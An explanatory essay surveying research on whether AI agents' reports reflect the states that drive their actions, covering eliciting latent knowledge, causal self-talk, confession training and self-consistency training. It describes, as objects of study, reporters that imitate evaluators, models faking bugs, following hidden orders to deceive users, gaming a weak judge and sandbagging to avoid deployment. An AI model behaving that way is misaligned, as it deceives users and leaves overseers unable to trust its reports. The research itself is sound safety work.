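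Dreamer, a family of agents that train inside their own world models, gets similar protection by updating the model and the policy separately. It adjusts the world model to fit recorded experience, including the rewards. It then runs the model forward to produce imagined experience, which it uses to adjust only the policy and the value estimates. In the original version, the gradient passes back through the imagined steps to the policy, but the world model's parameters stay fixed during this update. MuZero, by contrast, trains its model only to predict rewards, values and moves.

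Even Dreamer's policy influences its world model indirectly, in a way that a stop-gradient can't prevent. As *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes, the policy also gathers the experience from which the model learns. Suppose a door is never open in the morning and is open 60% of the time in the afternoon. A robot that learns to come only in the afternoon will collect data in which the door is open 60% of the time. If its model doesn't represent the time of day, its estimate of the chance that the door is open will drift towards 60%, and its answer to a question about the morning will be badly wrong.

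### Accurate about the wrong things

A model trained purely for prediction may still be a poor guide to action. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. Engineers train the model to assign high probability to observed events, then use it to earn rewards that played no part in that training. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), concludes that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

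One cause is limited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images and uses its capacity on the background instead of on small moving objects. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a ball covers 20 of them. A model that draws the ball perfectly but gets every background pixel wrong by 0.1 has a total squared error of 99.8. A model that draws the background perfectly but leaves out the ball, with an error of 1 on each of its pixels, has a total of only 20. Training to reduce prediction error would favor the second model, even though a player needs the ball and not the background. An agent with that model could answer questions about the background and still play badly, whereas a value-equivalent model can leave out the background altogether.

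*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective. A classifier learns to tell real events from the model's predictions. The model learns to make its predictions look real, and the policy learns to avoid situations where they don't. Unlike the naive sum in the door example, this objective is a lower bound on the agent's true expected reward, so imagining open doors can't raise it above what the robot would actually get. But the model is still trained for its contribution to reward, which doesn't ensure that it will be accurate about facts that matter only to someone questioning the agent.

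*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes the mismatch as often tolerable for an agent with one task in a stable environment, but critical when the environment changes after training. The mismatch presumably also matters when people question the agent, since they often ask about situations it hasn't been in lately.

### Robots that can do without the instruction

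A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer". Engineers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. Many VLAs add a smaller network, the *action expert*, which uses the first network's activity to produce the robot's movements.

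This training can leave the instruction with very little work to do. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, compared a normal VLA with a version that never received instructions, on several sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
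| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

People who record training demonstrations tend to repeat one task in each scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a network can learn the right movement from the image alone. In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, and a network given no instructions succeeded about as often as it would by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

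Lian and colleagues put this as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the image v is known. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much the action a reveals about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. If each scene has only one task, both are zero, however well the robot performs. With ten equally likely tasks per scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a robot has to use the instruction to do well.

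The table shows that most of these tasks don't require a robot to use its instructions, but not that a robot trained with instructions ignores them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested that on five trained VLAs by changing the instructions. A linear probe on the late layers identified the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy, while behaviour stayed largely the same. When told *not* to do a task, the model π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

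The effect of removing the instruction varies widely, however. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO Goal. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, dropped only from 100% to 96% on LIBERO Object but from 98% to 12% on LIBERO Goal. The instruction matters most when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. The probe result is also less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can easily tell an empty prompt from a sentence that begins with "don't" even if the model doesn't represent what either one asks for.

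When the image and the instruction conflict, a VLA may follow the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA on short movements, each in a single direction, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the matching image, the predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With no image, this fell to 63%, perhaps partly because the model had never worked without one. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it fell to 35%. If that image had only confused the model, the figure would have been about 50%, so the image was pulling the movement away from the instruction.

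In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that two models, including π0.5, reacted strongly to empty instructions and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", but much less to the name of an object that wasn't there. This fits the other results fairly well, since the scene alone often doesn't determine whether to choose the left or right plate. Wulff and Cangelosi caution that their method shows whether language affects the movement, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

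All of these experiments tested how robots follow instructions, and none asked the robots to report anything. A robot that ignores the word "spoon" when it moves might still say correctly where the spoon is. The experiments do show that a network can carry information that has little effect on its movements, because its training never required it to use that information.

### What the action expert holds

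Grant and colleagues also looked for the activity that does control movement. They recorded activity in π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserted it while the model was doing another task in a different scene. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. The arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, although it went to the new one without the inserted activity.

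The inserted activity therefore seems to specify positions in the workspace more than an object. Grant and colleagues conclude that, in VLAs with a separate expert, the language network selects the goal and the expert holds the coordinates. The evidence varies between models. The same kind of insertion redirected SmolVLA in only 52.1% of cases and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%. In π0.5, a probe identified the goal only somewhat better from the language network (76.4%) than from the expert (62.6%). Still, the division suggests how a robot could describe a scene correctly from its language network while its arm moved to a wrong position held in the expert.

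Training can also remove information that links movement to language. Some VLAs translate movements into a limited vocabulary of codes, which the language network predicts like words. Engineers usually choose codes from which the robot can closely reconstruct the original movement. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, found that such codes carry less information about the verb in the instruction than the movement itself does, especially under heavy compression. A push may differ only slightly from a slide numerically, even though much larger variations may not change how a movement is described. When they also trained the codes to let a language model recover the instruction, the robot's success rate in simulation was 71.9%, compared with 42.7% for codes trained only for reconstruction.

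### Knowledge insulation

Learning to move can damage what the language network already represents. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trace this damage to how engineers attach the action expert, which starts with random parameters. If the expert's gradients flow into the language network, they change parameters that encoded useful knowledge before the expert has learned anything. In one example, the company's earlier model, π0, was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

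Freezing the language network would prevent the damage, but that network has never learned from robot data. The frozen version never succeeded in tests of putting household items in a drawer.

Their alternative, *knowledge insulation*, trains the two networks side by side on different signals. The language network learns to predict movements as codes, and it continues to practise ordinary tasks with images and text. The action expert learns to produce the precise, continuous movements that the robot will carry out. It reads from the language network through *attention*, in which a query Q from the expert is compared with keys K to decide where to read, and the values V are what it reads. Leaving out what the expert reads from itself, this is

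softmax(Q · sg(K)ᵀ) · sg(V)

The stop-gradients work as they do in the door example. Errors in the movement can change the expert's queries but not the keys and values in the language network. At run time, the robot uses only the expert's movements, because generating codes is slow. An earlier model took about 750 milliseconds to generate the codes for one second of movement.

On the drawer task, in rooms the robot hadn't seen, this method beat all the alternatives that Driess and colleagues tried. Without the stop-gradient, the robot followed instructions less well. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. But on DROID, a public benchmark, this method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference is too small to show which is better.

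A version trained without the gradient block also followed instructions well when its training included enough ordinary images and text. Driess and colleagues say that even the robot trained with the block is still far from perfect at following instructions, probably because correlations in the training data let it ignore the words. Blocking the gradient can't fix that, since a robot may never learn to use an instruction even if its knowledge of language is intact.

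The insulation works in only one direction, because the expert still takes input from the language network. Training on the coded movements also still changes that network, so the method falls well short of proposals to keep separate modules. Driess and colleagues measured how well the robot followed instructions, not how accurately it answered questions. One could reasonably expect a less damaged language network to give better answers, but someone would have to test that.

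### Driving models that explain one thing and do another

Some self-driving car models come closer to reporting because they write out their reasoning along with their planned path. A passenger who reads that the car is slowing for a pedestrian might take this as the reason for what it does next.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested how much the reasoning matters by leaving it out of training. Planning scores barely changed, but they fell sharply when information about the car's own motion and route was left out. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this test compares models with different training, so it can't show whether the path a trained model plans depends on the reasoning it has written.

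*CausalDriveBench* (2026) ran that test on two trained models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, by replacing their reasoning text. For the same scene, the inserted text called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had a small influence on OpenREAD once the images were removed, but no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 at all.

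During training, a driving model may learn to rely on the car's recent motion as a shortcut for predicting its path. A car travelling at 15 metres per second will be about 30 metres further on in two seconds if it holds its speed, and in most recorded traffic that prediction is nearly right. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners hardly responded to severely corrupted images but responded strongly to changes in the car's speed. It adds that these results don't show whether a hazard is missing from the model's activity or is present there without affecting the path. A driving model could therefore describe a pedestrian correctly and still not brake.

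The grid-world agent that Okcu and colleagues studied generated its move as a continuation of its reasoning, and adding one sentence to that reasoning could change the move. *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning alongside the path rather than as a step towards it. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence about an agent's next action only when the text helps determine that action.

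### The diamond in the vault

Human ratings can distort an agent's reports even if its world model is accurate and it acts on that model well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem, often called ELK, with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's machines. Its *predictor* takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tests many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

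Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, so the search might choose this plan. But to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent what happened to the camera. Engineers would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

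To do this, they add a *reporter*, which answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer harder questions honestly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the facts in the predictor's state and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer instead. Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault:

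| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so the ratings don't distinguish between them. If people make predictable mistakes, the ratings favour the wrong reporter. For example, if people mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

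In a vault with a human simulator, the search would choose actions using an accurate model of the theft, while the reporter would answer questions using a model of what people believe. The reporter would have learned to give the answers that training rewarded, which requires no separate intention to deceive.

### Can better labels tell them apart?

Christiano and colleagues look for labels that would expose the human simulator. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, and an observer might not think of that one. A reporter that imitated the observer would then get the answer wrong. But the reporter could imitate a more careful person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would pass the test and still fail on a trick that no person could understand.

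AI assistants could teach people enough about the world to label those tricks too. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person this process produces. But training might still give the predictor knowledge that people couldn't acquire with a similar amount of computing, even with AI assistance.

People might go further and adopt whatever world model predicts the videos best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", just as a list of the positions of every atom in the vault has no entry for diamonds. People would then have no obvious way to label the answers. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching such a model to human concepts *ontology identification*. They also examine ways to make training favour the direct translator without better labels, and argue that these are insufficient.

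Christiano and colleagues use worst-case arguments, rejecting a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples are therefore little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. They find it plausible at first sight that the basic strategy would work, since the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the easiest way to answer. Which reporter is easier to learn probably depends on the system. If the predictor's internal state corresponds closely to human concepts, translation is simple. If it doesn't, and the system has already learned from human writing how people judge things, imitating a person could be easier.

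Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The center ran a competition, and one announcement describes $70,000 in prizes for proposals from eight people. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay, rather than training a reporter to answer questions in general.

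### A proof about ratings

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define an *honest* answer as the one most probable according to the agent's own model, and a *truthful* answer as one that is correct. If a weather agent's model gives sunshine a probability of 60%, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out cloudy. They prove that under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives the same answers whether it is honest or truthful. This offers some hope of training honesty by rewarding correct answers.

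Two further theorems show how training can fail to produce an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the best possible ratings is dishonest, because it imitates the evaluator. Training may still produce such an imitator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that perfect ratings don't guarantee an honest agent, but not that training will usually produce a dishonest one. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over another that performs equally well on the training cases. Much of the conclusion follows from that assumption, since ratings of behaviour can't distinguish agents that behave identically. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and nobody knows in general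 whether they favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their analysis doesn't cover an agent whose model has no variable for the diamond.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes teaching a model how its outputs should vary with the quality of the oversight, then asking it for the output that would suit an ideal evaluator. For the vault, this might mean training with one camera, three cameras and a personal inspection, then asking for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who misses nothing. The model could learn from this trend to report the truth, or it could learn to imitate a person with very many cameras, who would still miss a trick that no camera can show.

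Other researchers look for the answer in the model's internal activity rather than its behaviour. According to Friedl and colleagues, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) provides language models that have hidden knowledge, for testing such methods. Two reporters that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, so a training signal that depends on the computation could in principle favour the direct translator. The proof covers only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from inside the model as a next step.

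## Can reports be tied to the state that drives action?

A human simulator can pass for an honest reporter partly because the system's actions don't depend on its answers. If an agent had to act on its own reports, a false report would lead it to act badly, so training on the task would favor accurate reports.

### An agent that relies on its own messages

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz of DeepMind tried this with agents in a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room contains a duck with one of four invented tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The ducks look the same, and the agent can read a tag only by entering the room and facing the duck. In each trial, the agent starts in the central room, receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and earns a reward if the first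 duck it touches has that tag. The tags usually stay where they are between trials, but 10% of the time the program shuffles them. The agent therefore has to remember where each tag is and notice when its memory is out of date.

The agent's memory is a list of numbers. A decoder trained on the tags' true locations reads this memory, much as a probe would, and produces a message about where the tags are. By itself, the decoder shows only that the memory contains this information. Feeding its message back into the agent at the next step doesn't help much, because the memory already contains everything in it and the agent can ignore the message.

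Causal self-talk gets round this by resetting the memory to its state at the start of the episode while leaving the latest message in place. The message is then the agent's only record of where the ducks are. The method has three variants, which train the agent to do different things after a reset:

- In the *reinforcement learning* variant, resets happen during play, with a 3% chance at each step. The agent learns from the rewards it collects afterwards, so a message with the wrong room in it can cost it a reward.
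- The *memory reconstruction* variant uses recorded play. It penalises the squared difference between the memory the agent rebuilds from the message and the memory it would have had without the reset.
- The *policy distillation* variant also uses recorded play. It penalises any difference between the agent's action probabilities with and without the reset.

Roy and colleagues first checked whether the agent's next room matched its message. Agents with a plain decoder did about as well on this as agents trained with causal self-talk. Then they replaced the message with one that put the requested duck in a random room, and recorded whether the agent went there. Changing the message can't affect an agent with a plain decoder, and it had only a tiny effect when the message was fed back to the agent. It had a much larger effect on agents trained with any of the three variants of causal self-talk.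 A researcher who only compared the agents' reports with their behaviour would have missed this difference.

Those results are for messages that listed a room for every tag. When the message was a sentence about one duck, reinforcement learning worked best and policy distillation worked moderately well. Memory reconstruction either had little effect or stopped the agent from learning the task properly. In another test, the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial and put the true locations in the message. The agents could use those locations to find the right duck.

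The main weakness is that the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they changed its message, so the tests don't show which one the agent would follow if the two disagreed. In normal play it has both, so it may act from memory and use the message only as a backup. The message also has to contain everything the agent needs after a reset, which is realistic for four ducks but not for most tasks. Reinforcement learning may have done so well because accurate messages earned more reward in this game, which Roy and colleagues say won't always be true.

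They hoped the idea would be extended to other kinds of systems. More recent work on language models has similar aims, but the methods below score what a model says or does without making the model depend on a message from itself.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a language model reasons with the same representations it uses to report, changing what it is disposed to say should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

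Researchers took 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for training, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start each one, and stopped it at a random point. They then asked it a question, such as whether it should be thinking about any principles. To get an answer to train on, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the same answer without them. They trained only on this answer, not on anything the model did in the task.

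In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and faked one by editing the code. The model had to continue each record with a short progress summary. A grader scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more business. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection that training had made more active, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

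| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the faked bug, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The result for the hidden order is much weaker. Removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18 (lower is better), but it also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. The trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of it must depend on something other than the vectors.

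These results support the idea that reporting and silent reasoning share representations. But both tests measure what the model tells someone. In the first, the bug was already fake when the model took over, and the training made it more likely to admit this. Nobody tested whether the model would fake fewer bugs. The reflections also weren't trained to be accurate descriptions of the model. They state principles it ought to consider, and the researchers hoped its behaviour would follow. If it hadn't, the model would have learned to talk about principles it didn't act on.

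### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honest reports separately from good work. After a model finishes a task, it is asked for a *confession*, which states what a good answer should have achieved, whether the model's answer achieved it, and any doubts or conflicts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward the cheating earned.

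Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect confessions to work even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has a higher expected reward than trying. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact line where the model cheated, so the judge might accept it 90% of the time, which gives confessing a higher expected reward than lying.

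A test of this used a deliberately weak judge and writing tasks that specified how many words each sentence should have. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting these failures in the answers. The model admitted them more reliably in its confessions, which the same judge scored, and the confessions ended up close to 100% accurate.

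The source of the confessions is less clear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a standard proposed by Šekrst, under which a machine's self-report is evidence about an internal state only if that state produced the report and the report is about that state. A confession about word counts can be accurate without meeting this standard, because anyone can count the words in the finished text, and the model may simply be rereading its answer as any other reader would.

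The confessing model could also be using more than the text. Barak and colleagues point out that it has the same parameters as the model that did the task and can still access the activity it produced while working. Confessions also work for models that write out no reasoning, so they don't depend on a written record of it, but the confessing model can still read the answer. A better test would be to have the model write confessions for its own work and for a different model's work. If it did equally well on both, access to its own activity would add little. Barak and colleagues proposed this comparison but hadn't yet made it.

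Other results from Barak and colleagues suggest that confessions cover what a model did better than why it did it. After training, models that had misbehaved were generally more likely to say so and to count it as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. The researchers note that these tests weren't designed for confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing.

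### Teaching a model to predict its own workings

Researchers can often test what influences a model's answer by experiment, so they can also train models to describe those influences. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing the hint changed the model's answer. They then trained a model to predict the result. In a second task, they replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from another sentence and trained a model to predict the effect on the output.

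To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they trained two models to explain Qwen3-8B, one of them Qwen3-8B itself. The table shows how often each got the whole prediction right:

| Model making the prediction | Effect of the internal edit | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

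Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but removing it changed the answer in about half the cases. So a model's failure to mention an influence needn't mean that it can't learn to report it. Llama's results show that a model can learn much of this from outside, particularly for the internal edits.

Results from a third task suggest that Qwen's advantage may not depend on being the same model. The researchers asked several models to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between the two models' activity. The advantage apparently comes from having internal activity in a similar format, which closely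 related models share.

The model that gives the explanations also differs from the one it describes. Li and colleagues wanted to explain existing models, so they kept a frozen copy of the original and trained another copy to explain it. Training changes the second copy, so its explanations may no longer be true of itself. The method therefore produces a model that is well placed to explain the original, but it doesn't connect the original's own reports to its actions.

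### Moving the report or moving the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model says about its behaviour with what it does, and trains it to make the two agree. The explanation and the behaviour come from separate prompts, so the model can't read one while producing the other. Training can adjust the explanation, the behaviour or both.

Their first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and chance of landing heads. The model learned to produce typical sequences of flips for all of them, but was told the chance of heads for only half. It could imitate the other half quite well but couldn't say how biased they were. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a bias that made its own flips likely. If it produces seven heads and three tails, a stated bias of 0.7 has a log likelihood of 7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3 ≈ −6.1, and a stated bias of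 0.5 has one of about −6.9, so 0.7 gets the higher reward.

On ten coins kept out of this training, R², which is 1 when the stated biases match the flips perfectly, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins did no better, at 0.62. Ten coins is a small sample, but memorised answers couldn't have produced this improvement. The model seems to have learned a fairly general way to turn whatever governs its flips into a stated number. Of the results with language models here, this is the best evidence that training can connect a report to the source of the behaviour, though an edit to the model that changed both the report and the behaviour would be stronger evidence.

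The second experiment was about refusals. Before training, a model might say that it wouldn't help promote discrimination and then write an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Training the explanations made the model's stated rules more accurate, and another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from those rules rose from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead made the model follow its stated rules. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it didn't refuse many more harmless requests.

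A model can state an accurate rule for its refusals without drawing on the process that produces them. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) notes that a model whose explanation fits its behaviour may have reached its answer by a different internal process from the one it describes. An outsider could also write an accurate rule from transcripts alone, given enough of them.

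Training both sides at once also lets a model become consistent by abandoning its task. In the coin experiment, a model that imitates a fair coin can't average better than −6.9 for ten flips, whatever bias it states. A model that says the coin always lands heads, and then produces ten heads, gets a perfect score of 0 every time, but it no longer imitates the coin. Pres and colleagues avoided this by training only the stated biases in that experiment. A related paper, *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), recommends combining any consistency reward with an ordinary training signal from real data or rewards, to rule out such trivial solutions.

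### Why agreement isn't enough

The trivial solution for the coin is easy to spot, but rewarding agreement can also fail in ways that look like success. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point on average by pushing a door it isn't allowed to push, and nothing by waiting. Its designers notice that it says pushing isn't allowed and then pushes, so they add half a point whenever its answer matches its action.

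| Action | Answer | Points for the task | Points for agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | "Not allowed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | "Not allowed" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Push | "Allowed" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The robot does best by changing its answer. Increasing the bonus doesn't help, because the robot also gets it for the false answer. If the designers can check the answer independently and give 2 points for a correct one, the robot does best by pushing and admitting that it isn't allowed, for 3 points. This is roughly what confessions aim for. To make waiting the best choice, the designers need both the reward for a correct answer and an agreement bonus of more than 1 point.

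An alternative is to let the robot's judgement veto any action it judges to be wrong, but Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that a veto can make an agent worse even if its judgements are usually right. Engineers could try to build such a veto by having the robot write down its verdict before it acts, since a written BLOCK influences what language models choose.

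The argument is about agents that keep a belief while judging that they aren't justified in holding it, which philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. In the main example, an agent examines some software and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that the software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The warning is mistaken, but the agent accepts it and still believes the flaw exists.

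Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns a point, keeping a badly reasoned one loses a point, and giving up either kind scores zero. An agent that gave up everything would score 0, and one that kept everything would score −800.

Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the well-reasoned conclusions and 45 of the others, and keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It scores 95 − 45 = 50. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified can't use this signal and relies on a different clue. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, it judges them as follows:

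| Judgement | Well reasoned | Badly reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | 38 | 1 |
| Not justified | 57 | 44 |

With a veto, the agent would keep only the conclusions in the top row, and its score would fall from 50 to 37, even though the judgement is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto can affect only the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion, and in those the judgement is wrong more often than right.

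A different agent might keep a bad conclusion that its judgement correctly rejects. Agolli describes an auditor that decides someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number. Numbers in that ledger aren't unique, so the auditor should drop the conclusion. From the outside, the auditor and the security agent are in the same position, since each believes something it judges to be unjustified. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not whether to change the belief or the judgement. Rewarding agreement doesn't settle this, because the auditor would get the same reward for learning to approve of its mistake as for correcting it.

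The figures in this example are invented, and Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works this way. The evidence for the individual parts is suggestive. In a study by Orgad and colleagues, a probe separated a model's right and wrong answers with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. But those scores measure whether answers are correct, and nobody has yet measured an internal signal for whether the reasoning was sound. There is also evidence that using a model's self-assessments can do harm. When models review their own answers without outside feedback, they turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. When their own grades determine their rewards, the grades rise but the answers don't improve.

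Agolli's alternative is for the agent to check a conclusion it judges negatively instead of withdrawing it. If the agent also had to report its conclusions under the same scoring, it would gain a point for each sound one and lose a point for each unsound one. Suppose it could verify any conclusion for 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while verifying them first and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the judgement approves, checking would lose more points than it saved. The agent can choose well between checking and not checking only if its judgement can still disagree with what it believes.

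## Should designers keep the two apart?

A judgement is a useful check on an action only if the two can disagree. Some researchers would ensure this by building the part of an agent that describes the world separately from the part that decides what to do. They differ on where to separate the two, and some would leave out the deciding part.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. He proposed an agent with six modules. In the delivery robot, they might work as follows:

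- *Perception* estimates the current state, including where the robot is and whether door 12 is shut.
- The *world model* predicts what will happen if the robot pushes the door.
- The *cost* module measures how bad a state is for the robot. Engineers hard-wire one part of it and train the other, the critic.
- The *actor* searches for the best sequence of actions.
- *Short-term memory* records states and their costs.
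- The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

The value of delivering the parcel belongs in the cost module, so it shouldn't affect the prediction about the door, but in practice it might. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module can pass gradients back to the modules that supply its input. Unless engineers block those gradients, training the robot to lower its costs could distort its predictions.

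The robot could also act without using its predictions. In a talk, LeCun (2022) described a reactive mode in which the policy computes an action directly from the perceived state, and the world model's prediction is optional. If the robot pushed a locked door in this mode, a correct prediction that the door would stay shut would not explain the push.

None of the six modules answers questions, so engineers would have to add a reporter, which could turn out to be a human simulator. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), LeCun's new company has $1.03 billion to develop AI that handles the real world better than products like ChatGPT do.

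### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system with no actor. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways of affecting the world. Their *Scientist AI* would have intelligence but no goals, and could only output probabilities.

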